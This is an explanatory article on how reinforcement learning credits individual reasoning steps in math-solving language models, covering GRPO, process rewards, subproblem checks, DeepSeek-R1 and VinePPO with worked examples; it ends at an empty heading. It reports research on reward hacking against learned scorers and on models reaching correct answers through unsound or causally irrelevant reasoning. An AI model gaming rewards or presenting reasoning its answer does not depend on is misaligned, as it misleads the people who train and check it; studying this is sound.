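# Rewarding reasoning steps through subproblems at intermediate states

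## Why a correct final answer says little about each step

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts at a task and trains the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. For a language model that solves mathematics problems, the score usually depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one. This check is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it gives a single score to the whole solution, which can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives about 500 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as typical for a solution to a grade-school problem, and 10,000 to over 30,000 for hard competition problems. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of the solution contributed to the score. One group of methods approaches it by posing a smaller problem partway through the solution and checking whether the model can solve that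 problem.

### The basic terms, on a small problem

How many positive divisors of 360 are multiples of 6? A reference solution, meaning one known to be correct, has three steps. Step 1 factors 360 as 2³·3²·5. Step 2 counts the possible exponents. Every divisor has the form 2^a·3^b·5^c, and in a multiple of 6 both a and b must be at least 1, which leaves 3 choices for a, 2 for b and 2 for c. Step 3 multiplies these counts to get 12.

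The model in training is the policy, a rule that gives probabilities to possible next steps. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. Because the sampling is random, two rollouts on the same problem usually differ. An intermediate state is the problem together with all the steps written so far. After step 1, for example, it is the question about 360 followed by the line "360 = 2³·3²·5". A transition adds a step to one intermediate state to produce the next. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes these transitions as deterministic, because the next state is just the old text with the new text appended. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to return to an intermediate state by feeding the partial text back to the model, whereas most other settings for reinforcement learning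 only allow a restart from the beginning.

A verifier is a program that checks an answer. Here it would compare the last line with 12 and return 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. This score is an outcome reward, which means it depends only on the final result. A process reward is a score for an individual step. One source of process rewards is a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score the steps of a solution.

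The solve rate of a state is the share of attempts from that state that reach the correct final answer. With rewards of 0 and 1 it estimates what the reinforcement learning literature calls the value of the state, V(s). Advantage measures how much better a step or rollout did than a baseline. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, a positive advantage makes the action more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. For a single transition, Kazemnejad and colleagues use the change in value:

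A(step) = V(state after the step) − V(state before it)

If a policy solves the 360 problem in 2 of 10 attempts from scratch and in 5 of 10 starting from the factorisation, the estimated advantage of step 1 is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. This estimate is rough because it uses only ten attempts per state.

### One advantage for the whole rollout

Much current training never looks at the states in between. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as a cheaper replacement for an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict values along the way. GRPO drops that second model and compares rollouts with each other. For each problem it samples a group of G rollouts, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes for rollout i

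A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. With an outcome reward, every token of rollout i then receives this same A_i.

In a group of four rollouts where one answers 12 and the others fail, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5. Every token of the successful rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5, including the tokens of any pointless detour. Every token of a failed rollout gets −0.5, even if it is part of a correct factorisation of 360.

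This is slightly less crude than it looks, because when rollouts open with the same text, their contributions to that text add up. Suppose the successful rollout and two of the failed ones open with the same factorisation, word for word. Their contributions there are 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which sum to +0.5, so the net effect is to reinforce the factorisation. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove more generally, in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, that when rollouts share an identical opening, GRPO acts as if it had rewarded that opening with the average outcome of the rollouts that pass through it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over tokens. They often found such shared openings in real training runs. But the effect ends at the first token where the texts differ, and it requires at least one rollout in the group to do better than the others.

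### Four rollouts that all fail

On a hard problem, there may be no such rollout. In the group below, all four attempts give a wrong final answer, although three complete step 1 and one of those also completes step 2. A step counts as completed if the attempt reaches the reference solution's result for that step.

| Rollout | What it does | Final answer | Steps completed | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
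| A | Factors 360 as 2²·3²·5, then computes 2·2·2 | 8 | none | 0 |
| B | Factors correctly, then counts all divisors: 4·3·2 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Factors correctly, requires a factor of 2 but forgets the 3: 3·3·2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Factors correctly, finds 3, 2 and 2 choices, then adds them | 7 | 1 and 2 | 0 |

The mean reward, every r_i − mean and the standard deviation are all 0. The formula therefore gives 0/0, and in that case the training code sets all the advantages to zero. Rollout D needed one different operation to succeed but gets the same advantage as rollout A. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists both faults: an all-failed group gives no learning signal, and a near miss receives the same credit as an immediate failure.

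So these four rollouts give GRPO no signal about how to solve the problem. The policy may still change slightly, because many versions of the algorithm include a KL term, which penalizes drift from a fixed reference model and does not depend on the rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates this effect using 190 problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. On these problems, the advantage signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update.

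The case is not rare. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts has all-equal rewards with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight that is about 43% at p = 0.1 and about 92% at p = 0.01. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured it on a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems: a small untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, got either none or all of eight attempts right on 51.4% of them. (The figure includes the problems that were too easy, which waste computation in the same way.)

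One response is to choose problems better. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding this rule raised its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, from 42 to 50. Koyluoglu instead predicts before sampling which problems will give mixed results, and reports that *DAPO* needs about twice as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. Both approaches direct computation to problems that already give a signal, but neither gets any signal from rollout D. Choosing when to sample a problem can't help if the policy never solves it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of such problems the dead zone. Ordinary GRPO found a correct answer to only about 35% of that paper's hard problems, with sixteen attempts at each.

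Step scores would distinguish the four rollouts. Suppose that each completed step scores 1 and every other step scores 0. *DeepSeekMath* also defines a version of GRPO for step scores, which normalises them across the whole group. Each token then gets the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. The group has twelve step scores, four of them equal to 1, so a completed step normalises to about 1.35 and an uncompleted one to about −0.68. The sums are as follows.

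| Rollout | Advantage on step 1 | Advantage on step 2 | Advantage on step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.03 | −1.35 | −0.68 |
| B and C | 0 | −1.35 | −0.68 |
| D | +2.03 | +0.68 | −0.68 |

Training would now make the opening of D more likely and the opening of A less likely. B and C get zero even though both factored 360 correctly, because the two failures afterwards exactly cancel that credit. Scoring the steps does not settle how a training rule should distribute the scores.

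### Correct answers that rest on wrong steps

A rollout can also reach the correct answer through wrong steps. Suppose a rollout counts all 24 divisors of 360, claims that half of them are even, and concludes that 12 are multiples of 6. Actually, 18 of the 24 are even, and being even does not make a number a multiple of 6. The final answer is still correct, so GRPO would reinforce both mistakes if some other rollouts in the group were wrong.

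In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected cases like this from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards and sorted them into six types. One is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get the correct value, 1/4. Another is an error that doesn't affect the final answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks for |x|. In the "miracle steps" of the title, a confused derivation jumps to the correct result without justification. The team then gave stronger models 32 problems on which every correct answer from the smaller model had been unsound. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through flawed reasoning. Stronger models therefore have the same problem, though rates from a set selected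 this way are a poor guide to how often it occurs on ordinary problems.

Models also reach correct answers through faulty steps in other kinds of task. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from a supplied text, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to that text still reach the correct answer. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) provides 150 templates for engineering problems, in which a program computes every intermediate quantity along with the answer. Its arithmetic check found a displayed calculation that did not follow from its own numbers in up to 23.2% of a model's correct answers. A domain expert ruled on 189 of these flags and confirmed 171.

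They also looked at wrong answers, such as rollout D. For the four weakest of their eleven models, wrong answers still stated 46% to 59% of the correct intermediate quantities, while chance matches would account for at most 17.5%. Up to a quarter of these models' wrong answers contained every intermediate quantity. An outcome reward gives all of these answers 0, regardless of how many intermediate quantities are correct.

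### Three kinds of subproblem

One way to score steps without having people read every line is to pose a smaller problem whose solution a program can check. The literature describes three kinds of smaller problem, which differ in what the solver must produce.

A **continuation subproblem** is the task of finishing the original problem from an intermediate state. For example, the policy receives the question about 360 followed by "360 = 2³·3²·5" and completes the solution several times. The verifier then counts how many completions reach 12, the answer to the original problem, so it needs no other answer.

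A **milestone subproblem** is a separate question whose answer is an intermediate result of the solution. For example, the question might be "What is the prime factorisation of 360?", and the verifier would compare the reply with 2³·3²·5. Somebody has to write the question and supply its answer, usually from a reference solution.

A **remaining goal** is a statement that still has to be proved after a step of a formal proof. Formal proofs are written for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step and tracks what is left to prove. For example, the first step in proving that exactly 12 divisors of 360 are multiples of 6 could leave two goals. One is that these divisors are exactly the numbers 2^a·3^b·5^c with a from 1 to 3, b from 1 to 2 and c from 0 to 1. The other is that there are exactly 12 such numbers.

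### What a solved subproblem can show about a step

A successful continuation shows that this policy can get from this state to the right answer, not that the last step was correct. Starting from rollout A's false factorisation, the policy might recompute 2²·3²·5, get only 180, correct the line and arrive at 12; *GRACE* documents this kind of self-correction. The policy can also succeed without relying on the written steps. When Mang and colleagues made their model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. They think memorised answers explain a significant part of this. A policy that has memorised "12" will produce it whether or not the preceding step was correct.

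The useful quantity is therefore the difference in solve rate before and after the step, rather than the success itself. When Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated these differences on competition problems, most steps showed little or no advantage over the state before them. Such a step can be correct and still leave the solve rate unchanged, for instance if it restates the question. The difference also depends on the policy. If a policy always adds the numbers of choices where it should multiply, its solve rate after a correct step 2 is zero, so step 2 gets no credit. Zhang notes more generally that plausibility, predictive value and causal contribution are separate quantities, and that a causal claim must state what would have happened if a different step had been taken from the same state.

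Milestones come closer to checking the content of a step, since the verifier checks an intermediate result. A solved milestone shows that the policy can produce that result when asked. The policy behind rollout A might well factor 360 correctly when asked directly, but the person who wrote the question has already done part of solving the problem by deciding that the factorisation matters. A matching value is also weaker evidence than a sound derivation. Gull and colleagues inserted 60 misstated rules into the reasoning behind correct answers, and their automatic checks of numbers and arithmetic flagged none of them.

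A missed milestone is also ambiguous, because a valid solution may take another route. For example, to count the divisors of 360 that are multiples of 6, one can use the fact that each is 6 times a divisor of 60, and 60 = 2²·3·5 has 3·2·2 = 12 divisors. This solution is shorter than the reference and never factors 360, so a check that only looks for 2³·3²·5 in the text would penalize it.

When the subproblems are the goals remaining in a proof assistant, an unsound step can't lead to a complete proof by luck. If every goal a step leaves can be proved, so can the whole theorem, and the step was sound. Proving only one of the goals is much weaker evidence. If the step had mistakenly let b run from 0 to 1, there would still be exactly 12 such numbers, and the second goal would be easy to prove, but the first would be false, so it could not be proved. Even a complete proof doesn't show that the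 step was a good choice, since a sound detour also leaves provable goals.

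## DeepSeek-R1: training on final answers alone

Step rewards require extra rollouts, written questions or a second model, so the fair comparison is with training without step rewards. The best-known example of such training is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### The reward and the results

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples, on the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores. Training used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and a reward with two equally weighted parts, neither of which depended on the content of the reasoning. The model earned the accuracy reward in mathematics if a program found that its answer matched the known one, and in programming contests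 if its code passed a set of test cases. It earned the format reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags.

Training ran for 10,400 updates with 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the most common answer among several attempts counted as the model's answer. The average human competitor scores lower. The rollouts also grew longer, and the model began to recheck its work and try alternative approaches, although neither habit was directly rewarded.

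A single score per rollout can still train the steps in the middle of a solution. A useless detour appears in successful and failed rollouts alike, so its positive and negative advantages tend to cancel over many groups. A step that raises the solve rate appears more often in successful rollouts, so its advantages are positive on balance. With enough rollouts, an outcome reward therefore pushes each step in roughly the same direction as an exact step advantage would. The drawback is that the signal is noisy, and reducing the noise requires more samples.

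R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples before applying reinforcement learning, then did another round of each. It also added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This reward depends on the reasoning text, but not on whether the reasoning is correct, and it slightly lowered performance.

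### Why DeepSeek used no learned scorer

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used neither a PRM nor a neural model that scores final results, because the team had observed reward hacking when such models supplied the reward in large-scale training. The team also wanted to avoid retraining a reward model, which takes substantial computation and complicates the whole training process.

A later stage of R1's training gives some support to the first reason. DeepSeek used learned reward models in that stage because no program can check whether a reply is helpful or harmless. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates because it had found that more training against them could lead to reward hacking. But these models did not score individual reasoning steps, so this is evidence about learned scorers in general and only indirectly about PRMs.

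These objections are all weaker for a subproblem whose answer a program can check. There is no scorer to retrain, and a policy has less to exploit in an exact comparison than in another network's judgment. Checkable subproblems do have other requirements, such as additional rollouts or reference solutions. R1 made a large gain without step rewards, but finding out whether good step rewards would have added to it would require training a second R1 with them.

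### A theorem in favour of outcome rewards

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, outcome rewards have only a modest disadvantage compared with rewards for each step, even though a single number has to cover many steps.

In their setting each step has a true reward, and a rollout's total reward is the sum over its steps. The learner sees every step's reward under process supervision but only the total under outcome supervision. From a set of rollouts, they fit a reward model r̂ by least squares, choosing step rewards whose sums along each rollout come closest to the observed totals. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use r̂.

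The obvious worry is that errors cancel. A model that overvalues step 1 by 0.3 and undervalues step 2 by 0.3 matches the totals perfectly. The proof limits this by looking at states that many rollouts pass through. Suppose rollouts reach the same state by different routes and leave it in different ways. What happens after the state does not depend on the route into it, so an error that varied with the route could not cancel against every continuation. If the totals fit well, the errors before and after a frequently visited state must each be nearly constant. The bound that follows is

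|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here J(π) is the true expected total for a policy π, and J_r̂(π) is the total that the fitted model predicts. H is the number of steps, n the number of rollouts in the data, |R| the number of candidate reward models, and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

C measures how well the data cover the steps that π takes. It is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of the probability that π visits the state and takes the step to the same probability for the policy that collected the data. If π relies on a step that the data rarely contain, C is large, and if the data never contain it, the bound is infinite. When C is bounded, the error grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, so Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder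 than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors.

The coverage assumption is much more restrictive for language models than for tasks in which different routes lead to the same state. Take a task of ten steps with two options each, where the data come from random choices and the policy of interest always picks the right option. If the state records only which step comes next, each ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, so C = 2. For complete rollouts the ratio would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the theorem is valuable because it depends only on the smaller number. But a language model's state is the whole text so far, so different texts are always different states. Random choices produce the right ten-step text with probability 1/1,024, so C is also 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They note that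 when tokens are appended to a growing text, coverage of steps essentially becomes coverage of entire rollouts. Standard guarantees for process supervision also depend on C, so the two kinds of supervision remain comparable in theory, but both guarantees become very weak.

Even with good coverage, two problems that are equally difficult up to polynomial factors can require very different numbers of rollouts. To keep the error in the bound fixed, the number of rollouts n has to grow with H³, where H is the number of steps, so going from 10 steps to 20 requires eight times as many rollouts. This is an upper bound, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove the factor. The theorem also counts samples for a procedure that fits a reward model first, which GRPO does not do. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap practitioners see between outcome and process supervision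 is probably due to limitations of the algorithms.

Another difference matters more for subproblem rewards. The theorem concerns recovering step scores from their sum, but a check of the final answer doesn't provide that sum. If each completed step on the 360 problem scored 1, the totals for rollouts A to D would be 0, 1, 1 and 2. The final-answer check gives all four rollouts 0, and no regression can recover the step scores from four zeros.

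Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the process reward without changing which policy is best. For text, each step's advantage is the change in solve rate, so the intermediate solve rates cancel when the advantages are summed, leaving the final reward minus the solve rate at the start. If the solve rate along a successful rollout goes 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1, the step advantages are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8. Every failed rollout on the same problem sums to −0.2, whatever steps it took. Raw solve rates do not cancel in this way, and Jia and colleagues prove that using them as rewards can produce a worse policy.

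### Problems the policy almost never solves

The coverage condition is similar to GRPO's need for mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. At a solve rate of 0.01, only about 7.7% of groups of eight are mixed, so it takes 13 groups, or 104 rollouts, on average to get one. R1's groups of 16 would be mixed 14.9% of the time, but each uses twice as many rollouts, so the number of mixed groups per rollout hardly changes. At a solve rate of 0.001, only 0.8% of groups of eight are mixed.

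Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, studied what this does over a full training run by training Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and testing it on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Average accuracy rose during training, as usual. Noukhovitch then grouped the problems by the model's accuracy before training. The hard problems were those it had failed in all 32 attempts, and the rest were split into a medium group, with an initial accuracy of 3.8%, and an easy group, with 22.7%. Most of the improvement came from the easy group. At the end of training, the model still failed most of the hard problems in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew Effect, after the saying that the rich get richer, and proposes a training method for the hard problems named Never Give Up, with experiments in mathematics and code.

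Thirty problems is a small sample, but other measurements show a similar pattern. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measured how much a problem's solve rate rose between one appearance in training and the next. The gain was 0.16 to 0.18 after one to six successes in eight attempts, but only 0.05 and 0.02 at the two extremes. These gains roughly follow p(1 − p), the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which is largest when successes and failures are equally common.

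The same paper followed 353 hard training problems. On the 60 that training revisited, the solve rate rose from 0.10 to 0.28. It did not change on the other 293 or on a separate set of hard held-out problems. Showing the model a teacher's derivation raised success on the problems shown from 12% to 59% but did not help with similar problems. So a first success is valuable, but on these problems it did little to help the model solve others.

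In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how many successes a policy needs to learn a rare step. They trained very small language models, of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, from scratch on a puzzle whose right answer was known exactly. When the right action was rare, a run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor was the expected number of groups in which the action would succeed, and a run had even odds of learning the action when that number was about 35. If this threshold carried over to a problem with a solve rate of 0.01, a policy would need about 450 groups of eight, or 3,600 rollouts. The exact threshold may well not carry over, since it shifted with model size and learning rate, but the expected number of successful groups remained the relevant quantity in their experiments.

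Training can also stall outside mathematics. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), a model had to find small targets in cluttered images. Its accuracy on hard images was 53.8% after 10 updates and 50.0% after 200. In the first 50 updates, 44.1% of groups contained no correct answer.

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) divides a model's errors into four layers. Errors in the first layer disappear if the model samples less randomly, and those in the second disappear if the most frequent answer from several attempts is used. In the third layer, the correct answer appears among the samples but is not the most frequent one, and in the fourth it never appears. GRPO reduced almost only the first two layers. The third grew because training strengthened the most frequent answer even when it was wrong, and the fourth did not change.

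### How firm the barrier is

Outcome rewards can sometimes teach a policy to solve problems it starts out failing. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) tests this on tasks that a model solves by acting over many turns. Before training, the model failed 40 of the tasks in all 64 trials. After 150 updates of ordinary GRPO with outcome rewards, it solved 27 of those 40 at least once in four trials, though only 7 in all four. The paper's own method, which assigns credit within trees of attempts, raised these numbers to 36 and 17.

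Part of the explanation is that a model can fail 64 times in a row on a task it sometimes solves. With a solve rate of 1%, this happens about 53% of the time. But this can't explain everything. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) ran a controlled study of a pretrained model on 80 problems in five levels of difficulty. On the two hardest levels, the model found no solution in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved these problems within 16 attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful solutions improved results faster at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving them.

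The difference between these results probably depends on whether easier problems in the training set teach something that the hard ones need. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this on an artificial graph-search task where the base model never produced a correct answer. They tried methods with denser rewards, incentives for diverse attempts and better credit assignment, but training only started working when they added easier instances of the task.

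Step rewards alone may not fix this problem. If a step's reward is the change in solve rate, and the policy fails from every state it reaches, every change is zero and the step rewards carry no more information than the outcome did. Training also needs problems that the policy can sometimes solve, and questions taken from a reference solution are one source.

The choice of training problems also involves a tradeoff. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual name for training against checks like R1's. Training on the full mixture of problems mainly improved performance on those that were already easy. Training only on hard problems raised accuracy slightly but steadily increased the share of previously unsolvable problems that the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. However, the model got worse at easy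 problems if this training went on for long.

A mixed group of correct and incorrect answers is necessary for learning but evidently not always enough. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* documents a substantial fraction of hard problems that a model occasionally answers correctly during training yet never learns to solve. The paper links this to flaws in the model's internal representations, which adding varied data did not repair.

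### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

A policy trained on outcomes can also become more accurate while its written reasoning becomes less useful. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (April 2026) measured this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, and they chose tasks on which it had intermediate accuracy before training.

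They defined two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) shows whether the model's answer depends on what it wrote. They cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability p_k of the answer it gave after the full text. With T tokens in all,

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before the first token of reasoning and never moves from there, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the text and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.27 (with logarithms to base 2).

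Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether an outside reader could reach the answer from the text. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

During outcome-only training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning the reasoning had almost no influence on the answer. On a matrix-manipulation task, for example, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that listed no intermediate matrices. But both measures rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

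To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the reasoning version finished about 5 points behind the direct one on average, while on the other tasks it finished 18 points ahead. The first group of tasks poses a problem for any method that rewards steps by their effect on the solve rate.

Two remedies worked to some degree. The first was to fine-tune the model on a stronger model's written reasoning before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 examples raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Larger sets of examples also raised accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. This improved the reasoning and left accuracy roughly unchanged,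 but it did not reliably help on tasks where the base model had almost no successes. The proportions may differ for a large model on long mathematics problems, because these models were small, had no earlier training in reasoning, and can learn to answer many of the tasks without writing anything down.

### What recent training reports disclose

In the December 2026 lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Nathan Lambert lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as one of the three standard methods for training a model after pretraining. A verifiable reward can come once at the end, as in R1, or at several points along the way, so you can't tell from the term alone whether a developer scores steps.

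Developers are more open about how much they sample. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning took about 5% as much computing time as pretraining for R1, and more than 170% as much for Beam, which the company Reflection released in October 2026. Beam's training used over 100 million rollouts, roughly twenty times as many as R1-Zero's. More sampling reduces the noise in outcome rewards and turns up rarer successes, so developers with this much computation may need step rewards less. But any method that gets more out of each rollout also saves far more computation now than it would have in January 2025.

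Written proofs have no final answer to match. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained its Nemotron model to prove olympiad problems, using 9,597 problems with 16 rollouts each. The rewards largely follow those of DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier DeepSeek model for proofs. Each run uses 128 computing nodes for training, 128 for generating rollouts and 16 for the judges that score the proofs. A judge has to read a proof's steps to assess it, even if it returns one score for the whole proof, so the distinction between outcome and process rewards is less clear here than in R1.

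## VinePPO: solving the rest of the problem from each step

VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, treats solving the rest of the problem from each step of a rollout as a subproblem, and credits each step with the change in solve rate. It needs no written questions or second model, but it needs a lot of extra sampling.

### From completions to credits

VinePPO drops PPO's second model, the value network or critic, and measures solve rates directly. It handles each rollout in a training batch as follows.

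1. Split the rollout into steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, each line is a step. On MATH, a set of competition problems, steps end at line breaks or punctuation outside formulas, and steps longer than 100 characters are split further where possible.
2. Return to the state before each step.
3. Sample K new completions from the current policy and check their final answers.
4. Take the share of correct answers as the estimated solve rate.
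5. Give every token in a step the change in this estimate as its advantage.

The finished rollout needs no completions, because the verifier has already scored it 1 or 0. VinePPO uses the completions only to estimate solve rates and does not train the policy on them, because their own steps have no credits.

### The credits for rollout D

Rollout D on the 360 problem went wrong only in its last step, where it added the numbers of choices instead of multiplying them. Suppose the policy's solve rates along the way are as follows.

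| State | Solve rate | Credit for the step just taken |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.25 | – |
| After factoring 360 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| After finding 3, 2 and 2 choices | 0.50 | 0 |
| After adding them to get 7 | 0 | −0.50 |

The factorisation doubled the chance of success, but the addition ruined it. Step 2 gets no credit even though it is correct and necessary. A policy that has the factorisation probably finds the three counts anyway, and only goes wrong when combining them.

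The credits in this rollout add up to −0.25, the final result (0) minus the starting rate (0.25). The intermediate rates cancel in any rollout's sum, so a policy can't collect more total credit by writing more steps.

### How noisy the credits are

The rates in the table are exact, but VinePPO has to estimate them. With K completions from each of two states whose true rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

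√( p₁(1 − p₁)/K + p₂(1 − p₂)/K )

Kazemnejad and colleagues use nine completions by default. The difference between two rates near 0.5 then has a standard error of about 0.24, as large as the first credit in the table. If both rates are exactly 0.5, as they are before and after step 2, the two counts out of nine still differ about 81% of the time, so step 2 would usually get some credit or blame by chance. The factorisation would get a negative credit in about 8% of cases. The blame for the addition is more reliable because the verifier determines the last rate exactly, which reduces the standard error to 0.17, a third of the size of the credit.

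Halving these errors takes four times as many completions, but the errors are unbiased, so they tend to average out over many rollouts. They also partly cancel within a rollout. If the estimate after step 1 is too high by 0.1, step 1 gets 0.1 too much credit and step 2 gets 0.1 too little.

### Comparison with learned value networks

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on each benchmark. They tuned the settings for PPO and reused them unchanged for VinePPO, so the two methods differ only in how they estimate advantages. Every method trained on 64 rollouts per question, not counting VinePPO's extra completions. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

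| Model and benchmark | Before RL | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

The gains over PPO are larger on MATH, the harder benchmark. There, an average update of the small model took 380 seconds with VinePPO and 80 with PPO. For the larger model, the times were 583 and 312 seconds. But VinePPO needed fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy, 9 times fewer for the small model and 2.8 times fewer for the large one. Overall, it reached that accuracy 3.0 and 1.51 times faster. It also saved the memory for the value network, which is 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

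To measure the value network's errors, the team ran 256 completions from each state and treated the share that were correct as the true solve rate. By the end of training, the network's estimates were within 0.05 of that rate for about 65% of states, while VinePPO's were that close for 70% to 90% of states throughout training. The network was much worse at comparing steps. Its choice of the best of five possible next steps from the same state was close to chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where the text is less like its training data, while VinePPO's errors shrank there because the policy's completions vary less.

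The same weakness shows up in more recent models. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard critic with sampled completions, checking only whether the critic predicted the right direction of change between two points in a solution. The critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one solution, the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had only one root, and the solve rate fell by 0.99, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.04.

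Their remedy needs no extra rollouts. They show that when a token changes the solve rate, the odds of success (V divided by 1 − V) get multiplied by the ratio

Pr(token | the attempt succeeds) / Pr(token | the attempt fails)

For rollout D, step 1 moves the odds from 1:3 to 1:1, so this factorisation must be three times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones. Since these factors multiply, their logarithms add. The TPPO critic therefore outputs one increment per token and sums them, rather than predicting each value from scratch. With the policy held fixed, this raised the share of correctly predicted directions only from 50.7% to 52.7%. Yet in full training runs on two Qwen3 base models, average mathematics scores were 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than with PPO. If a critic this inaccurate can help so much, some of VinePPO's advantage over PPO may be achievable without its sampling.

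Long solutions also require much more sampling. If the steps are of equal length and completions run about as long as the text they replace, sampling K completions per step for a rollout with S steps adds K(S + 1)/2 rollouts' worth of text. With nine completions per step, that is 18 rollouts for three steps and about 450 for a hundred. VinePPO's experiments capped solutions at 1,024 tokens, far shorter than current reasoning on hard problems. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) also raises the concern that the instability from fine-grained credit may outweigh its benefits over a long training run.

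### Why exact credits would change nothing on average

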